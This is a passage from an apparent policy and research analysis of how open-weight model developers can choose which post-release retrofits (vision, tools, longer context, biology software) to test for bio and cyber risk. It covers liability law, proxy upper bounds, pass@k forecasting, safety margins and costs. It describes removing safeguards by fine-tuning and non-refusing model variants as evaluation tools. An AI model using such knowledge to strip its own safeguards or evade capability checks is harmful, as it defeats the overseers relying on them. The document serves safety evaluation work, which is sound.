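- Manufacturers answer for later changes that they authorise or consent to. Making a change technically possible isn't consent. An open licence that expressly permits changes goes further than that, but it's unclear whether a court would treat it as consent.
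- The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Developers could dispute whether a company's free release of weights falls under this exclusion.
- It applies only to products that reach the market after the deadline for putting it into national law, which EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) gives as 9 December 2026.

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes the manufacturer of the modified version. Unless product safety rules set another test, a modification is substantial if it changes the hazard or increases the risk, and also changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment. Developers could therefore benefit from listing fewer foreseeable changes, because more later modifications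 would count as substantial and more responsibility may pass to other people.

Article 3(13) of the EU's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as using an AI system outside its intended purpose in a way that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The words about other systems fit retrofits quite well, and could cover a scaffold that sends photographs to a separate vision model and passes the descriptions to a text-only model.

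But the definition concerns AI systems, while a developer of open weights publishes a model that others build into systems. It also concerns use, and retraining a model changes the product itself. Intended purpose depends on what the provider writes in its instructions and advertising, so if a developer offers a model for general use, it's hard to say what falls outside that purpose. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, and the accompanying code of practice, matter more to open-weight developers.

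### Proposals written for AI models

The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) is a model bill for US states from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. It would make the developer of a frontier model its manufacturer, with an exception for substantial alteration by someone else. To use the exception, the developer would have to prove that the alteration caused the harm and changed the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen at release or at its last update.

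Under the bill, routine fine-tuning and connecting a model to a source of documents never count as substantial alterations. The same is true of any change that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". Publishing weights enables practically every change, so a literal reading would leave an open developer responsible for nearly all of them and is too broad to help anyone choose tests.

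The bill's list of factors for judging pre-release testing is more specific. If the developer has released the weights or may do so, the list includes testing whether fine-tuning can remove safeguards. It doesn't mention adding vision or lengthening the context window.

Some legal scholars would rely on ordinary negligence law, which concerns whether a developer took reasonable care. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that negligence law suits general-purpose models better than product liability does, and that product liability has trouble covering some situations, including open-source release. Choi, in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that giving a model away shouldn't exempt its developer from liability.

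Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of liability may discourage developers from investigating risks. In Compliance Magazine describes the same problem for ordinary products, where a manufacturer that lists a hazard in its risk assessment may seem to admit that the hazard is foreseeable. A developer's lawyers might therefore prefer that nobody list vision as something others could add to the model. A testing rule should depend on what a competent developer would have expected, so that developers gain nothing by leaving possible changes off the list.

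### Six possible criteria

Three of the criteria below draw on US AISI's draft guide to misuse risk, although the institute doesn't offer them as rules for choosing retrofits. The other three are inferences from the law and from what outsiders have done to recent models.

A developer could count a change as foreseeable if someone has published a method for making it. This criterion is inferred, but it resembles a defence in the European Union's directive, under which a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the manufacturer itself knew. The criterion is easy to check but far too wide, since researchers have published methods for almost everything, including training a large model from scratch. Requiring a method for the exact model would make it too narrow. That would exclude adding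 vision to DeepSeek V4 Flash, because WebBrain had to invent a rule for handling image patches in that model, even though the general method for adding vision had been public since 2023.

Changes that people have already made to similar models are stronger evidence. US AISI suggests forecasting a new model's capabilities from "proxy models", meaning similar models already in use. This method could easily be extended to forecast what people will add to a new model, and manufacturers of ordinary products already look at how people misuse their competitors' products.

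It can be hard to decide which models count as similar. GLM-5.2 has more than 30 times as many parameters as gpt-oss-20b, which had been given vision the year before. A developer that required a closer match in size might have called vision unforeseeable for GLM-5.2, but two groups added it within 36 days. The criterion can also be too broad if it counts a single hobby project, such as the little-used vision version of gpt-oss-120b, which shows only that a change is possible.

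Another possible test is whether the relevant attacker could easily make the change. US AISI's guidance covers models that people could "easily" modify to become dangerous. US AISI also tells developers to allow for any gap between the testers' resources and an attacker's. The guidance's appendix on biology describes three kinds of attacker outside governments: a lone actor or small group with little expertise, a person with advanced scientific training, and an organised group with some funding.

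The choice of attacker changes the answer enormously. OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least $1 million for computing, who could pay for a $2,000 vision retrofit 500 times over. For that attacker, the criterion selects almost everything. For a lone novice it may select too little, unless it allows for work that others have shared:

cost to the attacker = the smaller of the cost of making the change and the cost of getting a copy

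For vision on GLM-5.2, the second cost is now little more than that of a download.

One criterion is ordinary demand. If many people want a feature, somebody will probably build and publish it, and attackers can then use it too. This criterion is inferred, but it follows the same reasoning as the request by CDT and Data & Society that red teams have the scaffolds people commonly use. Demand explains why GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash got vision so soon. But users also want better fiction and a friendlier tone, which have little to do with severe harm, and few people want software for designing DNA sequences, although it may matter a great deal in a biological attack.

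US AISI recommends that developers list, before training, who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, and how the model could help with each. A developer can then rule out later changes that wouldn't help with any of those tasks. Used alone, this test includes too many changes, because a general improvement such as reading longer documents helps a little with almost any task. It also doesn't account for whether anyone will make the change, and it can miss changes that matter if the list is incomplete. US AISI points out that government agencies hold sensitive information about threats, so a company working alone may leave out a task.

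The last criterion is that the change is likely within a stated period. US AISI suggests leaving a margin for what attackers may learn about augmenting a model after release, but the main guide gives no period, so this one is inferred too. The length of the period matters a lot. If a retrofit has a constant chance q of appearing each month, then

chance that it appears within n months = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

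If q is 5%, the chance is 14% after three months, 46% after a year and 84% after three years. Whether a retrofit counts as likely therefore depends on the period chosen. "Likely" is also too high a threshold when the possible harm is severe, because a 20% chance that attackers will gain a dangerous ability justifies a test.

No single criterion works well, but they can be combined. A developer could count a change as foreseeable if it would help with a step towards severe harm and there is at least a 10% chance that the relevant attacker could make it or get a copy within the stated period. The developer would use public recipes, earlier cases and user demand to estimate that chance, instead of treating them as separate rules. The 10% threshold is a judgment and could reasonably be higher or lower.

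### An illustrative selection

This example uses a hypothetical text-only model that is popular and has a context window of 128,000 tokens. It can write tool requests but comes with no tools. The attacker is a small group with $10,000 and someone who can do ordinary machine-learning engineering. The scenarios involve biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the developer looks ahead one year. The ratings are illustrative judgments, not measurements.

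| Change | Public recipe | Made to similar models | Cheap for this attacker | Ordinary users want it | Helps with a harmful step | Likely within a year | Combined rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Test |
| Terminal (a command line) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Test |
| Vision adapter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Test |
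| Fourfold context extension | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Unclear | Probably | Borderline |
| Specialist biology tool | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Test |
| Heavy further pre-training | Yes | Unclear | No | No | Yes | No | Leave out |

Web search, terminal access and vision count as foreseeable under every criterion, so a developer can test them without first choosing between the criteria. The public-recipe rule is too broad because it also includes heavy pre-training, which this attacker can't afford.

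Judging foreseeability by user demand leads to a worse mistake, because it leaves out the biology tool. Such tools made a large difference when the US and UK institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on DNA and protein sequences, and they take little work to connect because the software already exists.

Longer context is a borderline case because little evidence suggests that it helps with anything dangerous. A developer could test it on a few long tasks and stop if the results didn't change.

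Whether heavy pre-training counts as foreseeable depends on the attacker. If it costs $500,000 (an invented figure), the small group in the example can't afford it, but the attacker OpenAI imagined can. The group could still get the further-trained model if a biotechnology company did the training and published the result, a possibility METR raised. The developer therefore has to decide which attackers it is worried about before deciding which changes to test.

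### Methods invented after release

A developer can't test with a method that doesn't exist yet. The Future of Life Institute's bill allows for this with a standard based only on what the developer could have foreseen at release or at the last update. That seems fair as a rule about blame, although it doesn't help the people harmed.

Often the developer can foresee the result without knowing the method. In early 2023 nobody could have described YaRN, but a developer could have guessed that somebody would find a cheaper way to lengthen a context window. YaRN needed about a tenth of the training text that earlier methods did. To allow for such progress, the developer could assume that every known change will become ten times cheaper within the period. For an attacker with $10,000 to spend, it would then consider changes that cost up to $100,000 today. The factor of ten is a rough guess based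 on YaRN alone, and some changes will hardly get cheaper.

A developer can prepare for an entirely new kind of change only by leaving a safety margin. US AISI says this margin should be larger when a risk is more severe or less certain.

Product law also imposes duties after sale. As In Compliance Magazine explains, a misuse that was unforeseeable at first may become foreseeable as more people do it, and the manufacturer may then have to warn customers or recall the product. A developer can't recall open weights, but it can apply what it has learned to its next release. Once outsiders have added vision to one model in a series, the developer can't reasonably call vision unforeseeable for the next one. The same applies to updates, as WebBrain's quick retrofit of DeepSeek's 0731 version shows.

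### Several cheap changes at once

The four changes marked "Test" in the example allow 11 combinations of two or more. Making all four would still cost the attacker well under $10,000, because only vision needs training. If each change independently had an 80% chance of appearing, there would be a 41% chance of all four appearing. The real figure is probably higher, because someone who sets up a scaffold for one tool can easily add others.

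It therefore makes sense to test the four additions together as well as one at a time. If the result is surprising, the developer can then remove them one by one, since an addition sometimes makes a model worse.

Combinations can also change which additions belong on the list, so the developer should judge each change as if the other likely changes were already in place. For example, a longer context window is more useful to a model that also has web search, which might move the context extension from borderline to worth testing.

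### How far ahead should a developer look?

Under the European Union's directive, an injured person generally loses the right to compensation after ten years, or after 25 if the injury is slow to emerge. These limits concern liability. They don't require anyone to predict ten years of changes, and for AI models such a prediction would be worthless.

Six months would have covered all the documented vision retrofits of 2026, but those involved popular models, so a year seems a more sensible minimum.

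Arguably, a developer should look ahead for as long as attackers would still want the model. An open model can stay in use for a long time, as gpt-oss-120b has. But adding vision to an old model creates little extra risk once a better open model comes with vision built in. A developer that expects this to happen in eight months could argue for looking only that far ahead. However, it would be relying on other developers to make the dangerous ability available first, and each of them could make the same argument.

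A fixed minimum of a year avoids that problem for changes the developer can name. Beyond a year, a list of specific retrofits would be mostly guesswork, so a safety margin is a better way to allow for what people might do.

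## Can a cheaper test set an upper bound?

A developer may be able to estimate the most a retrofitted model could score without building it. This takes an upper-bound proxy, a cheaper test or comparison that should give a score at least as high as any plausible retrofitted configuration would get. Suppose the limit on some test is 40%. If the proxy score is 25% and the retrofitted model can't exceed it, the model is below the limit. If the proxy score is 60%, the model could score anything up to 60%, so the developer has to test further.

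The hard part is showing that the retrofit can't outperform the proxy. Proving it would require building the retrofit, so developers have to rely on an argument instead, which differs for each kind of proxy.

### A stronger model

A more capable model that already has the feature can serve as a proxy if it is also better at the task being tested.

The phrase "upper-bound proxy" comes from the gpt-oss study, where Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI used it for a version of o3 that they had trained not to refuse. They used this version to estimate what attackers could get from the ordinary o3 by tricking it into answering or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. A model that never refuses should help an attacker at least as much as one the attacker has to trick. In the hacking tests, they used the ordinary o3 because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

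That makes o3 a reasonable bound on what attackers can get from o3, but not on what they can get from gpt-oss. After further training, gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on the tacit knowledge test. The difference may be noise, but the result shows that a generally weaker model can catch up with a stronger one on a particular task.

A stronger model may be more useful for setting an upper bound on how well gpt-oss could do with added vision. o3 accepts images, so OpenAI could have given it the virology questions with their photographs. A low score would have been decent evidence that gpt-oss with vision would also do badly, since gpt-oss did no better than o3 on most of the text tests and any vision added by outsiders would probably be cruder than o3's.

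The stronger model also has to score below the danger level. OpenAI's o3 met that condition in 2025, but the company was already treating its newer ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. A developer whose open model is close to the frontier may find that every stronger model is above that level, and then this method can't clear the open model.

### An existing product

Sometimes another company has already built something like the retrofit. OpenAI tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial research tool, to estimate how well DeepSeek R1 would do with a browser. Wallace and colleagues write that the tool is "implied to be" R1 with a browsing scaffold or further training, citing a news article and posts by Perplexity's chief executive.

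A product sets an upper bound only if its maker got at least as much capability out of the model as an attacker would. Perplexity had no reason to make its tool good at planning biological attacks. A commercial service may also refuse requests or limit how long it works on each one, and the company can change the underlying model at any time.

So testing a product gives better evidence of what a model can do than of what it can't. If Perplexity's tool had done very well, that would have strongly suggested that R1 could be dangerous with a browser, but a poor result would show only that this tool did badly. OpenAI used the tool's result as an estimate and didn't claim it was an upper bound.

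### A person in place of the retrofit

Testers can also supply by hand the information that the retrofit would have given the model. For vision, an expert describes everything in each photograph that might matter, and the text-only model answers from the description. For longer context, an expert picks out the relevant passages from a document too long for the model. O'Brien and others did something similar for search when they gave a relevant source to a model whose training data they had filtered.

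This gives an upper bound if the expert's input is at least as useful as the retrofit's would be. That is often plausible, because an image encoder may lose fine detail and a model with a very long context window still has to find the relevant passages itself. The work is also manageable, since describing the images for the 172 virology questions that Reflection left out would take 43 hours at 15 minutes per question.

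The bound fails if the expert leaves out something important. A virologist who doesn't suspect contamination might not mention that the liquid in a dish looks slightly cloudy, while a model with vision might detect it in the photograph. Someone who knows the answer would be less likely to miss the detail, but might give the answer away. Giving too much away is the safer mistake because it can only make the score too high, but it means more harmless models will need a fuller test.

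Ideal input works much less well when the model has to decide what to look at. An agent operating a computer may need hundreds of screenshots, each depending on its earlier actions, so nobody can describe them in advance. Similarly, no short selection can replace a long context that holds the agent's own work so far, or hundreds of worked examples that the model learns from together.

Published examples of this method in dangerous capability assessments are hard to find. The text-only virology questions that gpt-oss answered aren't an example, because they never needed images.

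### A related model with the feature built in

Some developers train several similar models and give only some of them vision. They can then test a model with vision in place of a similar one without it. OpenAI's o4-mini was a good candidate because it accepts images and performed similarly to gpt-oss on general science and mathematics tests. Wallace and colleagues had also trained a version of o4-mini not to refuse, though they used it to study the effect of filtering biology data.

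This method assumes that the sibling has at least as much knowledge as the open model and interprets images at least as accurately as the retrofitted one. The developer can check the first assumption by giving the sibling and the open model the same text questions. If the sibling gets 45% and the open model 50%, the sibling's score on the image questions isn't a safe upper bound. Adding the five-point difference to that score would be a rough correction.

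It is harder to compare the sibling's vision with that of a retrofit that doesn't exist yet. Outsiders can use an image encoder from another company's model, as Baseten did when it added Kimi K2.6's encoder to GLM-5.2. If the sibling is a year old, they may be able to borrow a better encoder than the sibling's.

### A model that someone has already studied in the laboratory

Laboratory studies with human participants are expensive, so a developer may want to reuse the results of an earlier study of another model. In what US AISI calls proxy model comparison, the developer gives both models the same questions, which is cheaper than running a new study, and uses the difference in their results to judge how much its own model would help in a laboratory. US AISI considers this especially valuable for organisations with limited resources.

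In its example, a laboratory study has found that model A gives people "sufficient uplift", or extra help, for making a virus. Model B scores significantly lower than A on questions about laboratory troubleshooting, so the developer might conclude that B's risk is manageable.

This doesn't follow as written, because if A gives a dangerous amount of help, B may give less and still be dangerous. For example, if A scores 70, B scores 55, and models start to be dangerous at 45, B is weaker than A but still ten points above the threshold. The reasoning works much better if the study found that A did not help enough to matter, because a weaker model would then probably be safe too.

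The quality of the original study also matters. A developer could cite the randomised trial of mid-2025 models to argue that a model with lower scores would be no more useful to novices. But that trial couldn't rule out a moderate benefit, so the developer's argument couldn't rule one out for the new model either. The argument would also fail if outsiders later gave the new model an ability that the studied models lacked. US AISI tells developers to judge their uncertainty partly by how the new model differs from the one studied.

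Another option is to test something easier than the harmful task. If a model can't find security flaws in short pieces of code, it probably can't find them in a large program. But a tool might supply what the model was missing, as the sequence software did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. US AISI also warns that easier biology tasks are often of limited use because the best models already match human experts on them.

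### What can many attempts show?

An attacker who fails once can often try again. Pass@k is the expected share of problems that a model solves when it gets k attempts at each, where one success is enough. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that success rates can climb to nearly 100% this way, but that running so many attempts can be prohibitively expensive. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, then for one problem

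pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 10%, a model has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts.

Testers don't know p, so they usually run n attempts at each problem, count the successes c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random include no success. With two successes in 20 attempts, the estimated chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 76%. Putting the observed 10% success rate into the simpler formula gives 65%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows with simulations that the simpler method is biased.

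Giving the shipped model many attempts at each task can stand in for testing it with some retrofits. A better scaffold may mostly make occasional successes regular. If that is all it does, the shipped model's score with many attempts is a rough ceiling on its score with the better scaffold in one attempt. This assumption fails when the retrofit adds an ability that the model lacks altogether. A text-only model cannot read a photograph however many times it tries, although it may eventually guess the answer to a multiple-choice question about one. The method suits hacking better than biology because a hacker can often tell immediately whether an attempt has worked.

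OpenAI also tried to predict how many attempts gpt-oss would need to do well on its hardest hacking challenges. Repeated attempts tend to fail for the same reasons, so Wallace and colleagues changed the formula to

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

This gives a percentage. The attempts are independent if α is 1, and each further attempt helps less if α is smaller. The paper fits this curve to its results and estimates that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. One caption gives the target as 50%, but the main text and the appendix both give 75%.

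Estimates like this depend heavily on α. Suppose a model solves 30% (an invented figure) of the challenges within 12 attempts. To reach 75%, it would need about 47 attempts if α is 1, about 181 if α is 0.5, and about 357 if α is 0.4. All three curves give 30% at 12 attempts, so the score there can't show which one is right. OpenAI's main hacking scores were for 12 attempts, and 367 is probably far more than it ever ran.

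*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves a more general version of this point. If testers make n attempts at each problem, the results generally can't determine the success rate for more than n attempts unless the testers assume something about how difficulty varies between problems. Adding more problems doesn't help. For example, an average success rate of 10% on the first attempt could mean that the model has a 10% chance on every problem, or that it always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. After 100 attempts at each problem, the share solved at least once would be nearly 100% in the first case and still 10% in the second.

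They also show that if F is the share of problems still unsolved after n attempts, the share unsolved after k attempts lies between F^(k/n) and F. The invented model that solves 30% within 12 attempts could therefore solve anywhere from 30% to 99.998% within 367.

A tester who uses the full record of successes on each problem can often narrow the range. Singh and Singh tried this with public results from 10,000 attempts per problem, mostly in mathematics. With the information from 16 attempts per problem, the highest possible failure rate at 1,000 attempts was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the model and the test. With 64 attempts, the range shrank to about 3% in the two cases that had been the most uncertain. Singh and Singh want testers who fit curves to report how much of a forecast comes from the curve's assumptions.

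The figure of 367 is therefore a guess about how much work an attacker would need to do, and the true number could be much lower. Wallace and colleagues think this many attempts might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker who searches open-source code for flaws in private, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. The expense may not deter attackers much, since at the $2.10 per attempt that Kassianik and colleagues allowed DeepSeek V4 Flash, 367 attempts would cost at most about $770 per challenge. A developer worried about repeated attempts could run that many on each of 39 challenges for about $30,000.

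### How large should a safety margin be?

A developer can also leave room for retrofits that it hasn't tested. The simplest way is a fixed margin, such as the earlier example's rule that a model must score below 30 when the limit is 40. A better rule would take account of how much the developer expects retrofits to help and how unsure it is:

cautious estimate = S + g + z × √(e² + u²)

S is the measured score, with standard error e, and g is the expected gain from retrofits, with standard error u. The multiplier z sets the level of caution. If the errors are normally distributed, a z of 1.645 leaves a 5% chance that the true score is higher than the cautious estimate. The developer releases the model only if this estimate is below the limit.

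These invented cases use a limit of 40 and a z of 1.645:

| Case | Measured score | Expected further gain | Combined uncertainty | Cautious estimate | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text-only model, effect of vision guessed | 28 | 6 | 5 | 42.2 | Don't release yet |
| Weaker text-only model, same guess | 20 | 6 | 5 | 34.2 | Release |
| First model again, with vision built and tested | 33 | 1 | 3.2 | 39.2 | Release |

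The first model would have passed the fixed ten-point rule, but here it needs a margin of 14.2 points. Building the retrofit replaces most of the guess with a measurement, which in this example is enough to clear the model even though its measured score has gone up. A developer that would accept only a 1% chance of being wrong would use a z of about 2.33, and then only the weaker model would pass.

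The formula's weak point is the expected gain, which is still a guess for vision on virology questions. The formula makes that guess easy to inspect but no more accurate. If the developer used the 14.5 points that GLM-5.2 gained from images on a general exam, its estimate for the first model would be 42.5 before any allowance for uncertainty. The formula also treats the gain as a single number, although several retrofits together may add far more than each would separately.

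Anthropic is one of the few developers to have put a number on its margin. Its 2023 safety policy set a 6× buffer between its models and a dangerous capability level, measured in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in method. Testers were to use 1% as much computation on elicitation as had gone into training the model. Some techniques in Davidson and colleagues' survey would have used up the whole buffer on their own.

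Anthropic dropped both numbers in October 2024. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it replaced them with general requirements to match the effort expected of attackers and to estimate informally how further research would improve the model. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to set a precise buffer. The July 2026 version doesn't set a numerical buffer either.

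Anthropic needs a precise margin less than an open developer does. Its 2024 policy required it to reassess its models after at most six months of accumulated improvements, and it can restrict a hosted model that turns out to be too capable. An open developer has to choose a margin that will last for as long as people use the weights.

Other papers support margins without saying how large they should be. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating test results as lower bounds and keeping conservative margins. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer only 25% for explaining how it allows for later improvements. Its framework mentions a "safety buffer", and the graders wanted to know which improvements or forecasts the buffer was based on. They also noted that reasoning models can often improve just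 by using more computation when they answer, which suggests that such models need a larger margin.

A developer could need a smaller margin if it put more effort into elicitation than any likely attacker would. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this option but says it is probably too conservative and a poor use of effort. The paper leaves the right amount of elicitation as an open question.

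### When a proxy is enough

A low proxy score can clear a model for a particular retrofit if there is good reason to think the retrofit wouldn't beat the proxy, and if the score is still below the limit after allowing for error. Expert descriptions of photographs could meet that standard for a fixed set of questions, and so could a stronger model with built-in vision if it did badly on the same questions. Results from a commercial product or a fitted curve aren't enough by themselves, because an attacker might easily beat them.

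Two proxies are more convincing than one if they would fail for different reasons. An expert may overlook a detail in a photograph, and a stronger model may be bad at virology, but they are less likely to both miss the same danger. If the two proxies give different results, the developer should probably build the retrofit.

The proxy also has to include the other changes that outsiders are likely to make. A test that gives the model written descriptions of photographs but no browser doesn't set an upper bound for a model with both vision and a browser. The developer can usually add a browser to the same test.

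A high proxy score doesn't show that the model is dangerous. US AISI notes that cheap tests may suggest a dangerous ability that more realistic ones don't confirm. It recommends using cheap tests to show that a model lacks such an ability, and moving to more expensive ones if the result is unclear or worrying. If the proxy score is high, the developer should therefore test the real retrofit or not release the weights.

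Proxies are most useful for models well below the limit. If a developer set its limit at the human experts' score on the text-only virology questions, no proxy for vision could show that GLM-5.2 or Beam stays under it, because both already exceed it without any additions.

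## What does the extra testing cost, and how can it be limited?

For a large developer, testing a model with four likely retrofits would probably cost about half a million dollars, or roughly 1% of what it spent on training. Most of that would pay for staff, since computing is cheap for an open-weight model, even with many configurations. A laboratory trial with human participants would add about $2 million and many weeks, so it makes sense only when cheaper tests leave serious doubt.

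### Building retrofits and running tests

The computing for a vision retrofit reportedly cost about $2,000 in the DeepSeek case, but labour can cost far more. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes teams that built hacking agents for a competition. One spent 17 hours on its design and another about 500. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) assumes that a cyber expert at Google earns $500,000 a year, which is $250 an hour over 2,000 working hours. At that rate, the two designs would have cost about $4,000 and $125,000.

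The developer also has to get each test working. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that setting up one agent benchmark could take a person-week, and that the team's shared software cut this to hours. The team ran nine models on nine benchmarks, making 21,730 attempts at tasks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per attempt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) uses the same records to estimate that running one agent through most of these benchmarks costs a median of about $800.

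Open-weight models can be much cheaper to test. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), running 40 construction-finance tasks five times each cost between $0.78 and $2.98 on open-weight models. The same number of tokens would have cost about $57 at Claude Opus 4.8's price.

Long tasks cost disproportionately more because the scaffold sends the whole history back to the model at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads a total of 210,000 tokens over 20 steps but 20.1 million over 200. Adding tools or a longer context window encourages long tasks, so it also makes each test run more expensive.

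Hacking tests may need very long runs. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt on 71 hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. UK AISI's summary of this work, *More compute, more capability*, says that about 8% of the challenges were solved only when models could use at least 10 million tokens.

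If every attempt used its full allowance, the suite would take 17.75 billion tokens. At the prices in *CFAgentBench*, that would cost between $1,400 and $5,200 for an open-weight model, and about $99,000 for Claude Opus 4.8. These rough estimates are probably high, because an attempt ends when the model succeeds.

Spending more doesn't always improve the result. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) compares two agents on a set of web tasks. One cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while the other cost $171 and scored 42%. A developer should therefore try several scaffolds on a few tasks before paying for a full run.

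### Paying experts and running human trials

Experts write test questions, grade long answers and provide the human scores that models are compared with. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) reports that experts earned about $100 an hour for work on GPQA and could solve at most two of its questions in that time. OpenAI had 12 experts answer the 52 questions in TroubleshootingBench. At the same pace and pay, this would have taken 312 hours and cost about $31,000. Some of the work may also go unused. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) kept 286 of about 460 attempts by human professionals, dropping those that failed, broke the rules or were on tasks outside its scope.

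A developer needs to pay for the human comparison only once, because adding vision to the model doesn't change the experts' scores. But it has to grade long answers again for each configuration. At 15 minutes per answer, grading 100 answers would cost about $2,500 each time.

The randomised trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million, according to a METR post (2026) by one of the people who ran it. The trial lasted eight weeks, but the whole project took four people more than a year. METR considers finding skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

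METR also points out that most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is straightforward once the participants are there. But a study comparing a model with and without vision may need many more participants. The original trial had about 77 people in each group. By a standard calculation, that is nearly enough for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 21.6%. Detecting a rise to 11.6% would take about 515 people per group.

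About 60% of the trial's participants with language models uploaded images, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* found that uploading more images didn't predict success at growing cells. This is weak evidence about vision, because people who were struggling may have uploaded more.

### What a delay costs

METR writes that developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing training and releasing a model. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. METR suggests testing each model with benchmarks and running human trials about twice a year to check that the benchmarks are informative. METR proposes this only for releases that developers can reverse, so the proposal doesn't solve the problem for open weights.

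Delaying a release may cost more than running the tests. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier language model at $50 million to $100 million. If such a model is worth at least that much and loses its value evenly over a year, each week of delay costs about $1 million to $2 million. This estimate is rough because some models stay useful for longer and a developer that gives its weights away may earn little from them directly.

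The developer can avoid much of the delay by building the retrofits on a near-final version of the model, as OpenAI did with its fine-tuning tests, and then adapting them to the final one. WebBrain moved its vision retrofit to an updated DeepSeek model within a week. Running tests in parallel also saves time. Kapoor and colleagues used hundreds of virtual machines to cut testing from weeks to hours.

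### How quickly the combinations multiply

Each optional change is either present or absent, so four changes give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 configurations, including the shipped one. The number of test attempts is

attempts = 2ᵏ × tasks × repeats

where k is the number of optional changes. Repeats are necessary because an agent may solve a task once and fail it the next time. The estimates below use the 71 hacking challenges, the higher open-weight price and the grading costs above.

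| Cost | One configuration | All 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking attempts, with five repeats | 355 | 5,680 |
| Computing for those attempts | Up to $5,200 | Up to $83,000 |
| Expert grading of 100 long answers | $2,500 | $40,000 |
| Separate laboratory trials | $1.9 million | $30.4 million |

A large developer could afford the computing and grading for all 16 but couldn't sensibly run 16 laboratory trials, although combining the trials would cost less than the table suggests.

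### Starting with cheap tests

The developer can run automated tests first, bring in experts if the results are inconclusive, and run a human trial only if doubt remains. The expected cost is then

expected cost = c₁ + q₁ × c₂ + q₁ × q₂ × c₃

Here c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the costs of the three stages, q₁ is the chance that the developer needs the second stage, and q₂ is the chance that it then needs the third. Suppose the automated tests cost $20,000, the experts cost $100,000 and the trial costs $1.9 million. If q₁ is 30% and q₂ is 20%, the expected cost is $164,000, compared with $2.02 million for running all three stages. Apart from the cost of the trial, these figures are invented.

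The first stage has to be good at detecting danger, because no later stage will correct a false reassurance. UK AISI found that the best models succeeded 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take a person about two hours when limited to 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks that take about 14 hours when the limit was 50 million. It wants testers to find a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether extra tokens still allow a model to solve harder tasks. If they do, a low score isn't a good reason to stop testing.

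Using fewer tasks is risky, especially when the scaffold is new. Ndzomga kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had solved, which cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. The smaller sets still ranked agents well but were worse at predicting their actual scores. The best predictive accuracy, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.90 under ordinary conditions but 0.65 with a new scaffold.

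A release decision depends on the actual score, so a ranking isn't enough. The method also removes tasks that most earlier agents failed, and these may be the tasks that a retrofit makes possible. A developer could use the method to decide which retrofits to examine first, but not to clear a model for release.

*EarlyEval* (2026) saves money by predicting the outcome of each attempt and stopping early. It kept success rates about the same on three agent benchmarks. A model with a new retrofit may recover from situations where earlier agents failed, so a developer should let some of the attempts that would be stopped run to the end as a check.

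### Testing everything together

Developers can also save money by first testing only the shipped model and a version with all four additions. If the combined version scores well below the limit, the developer has run two configurations instead of 16. If it scores high, the developer tests four more versions, each with one addition removed, for a total of six. This shows whether an attacker would need all four additions or only one, which affects how likely the danger is.

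A low score with all the additions can mislead because they can interfere with each other. Suppose the limit is 40 and the shipped model scores 25. With tools alone it scores 45, but with all four additions it scores 33, perhaps because the vision training made it worse at reasoning. Something similar happened to GLM-5.2, which almost stopped reasoning about images after Baseten's first round of training. The model in the example would pass the combined test, but an attacker could add only the tools and get the version that scores 45.

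To guard against this, the developer can also test each addition alone and each set of three. With the shipped and full versions, that makes ten configurations and leaves out only the six pairs. The developer should judge the model by its best result across the ten, because an attacker can choose which configuration to use.

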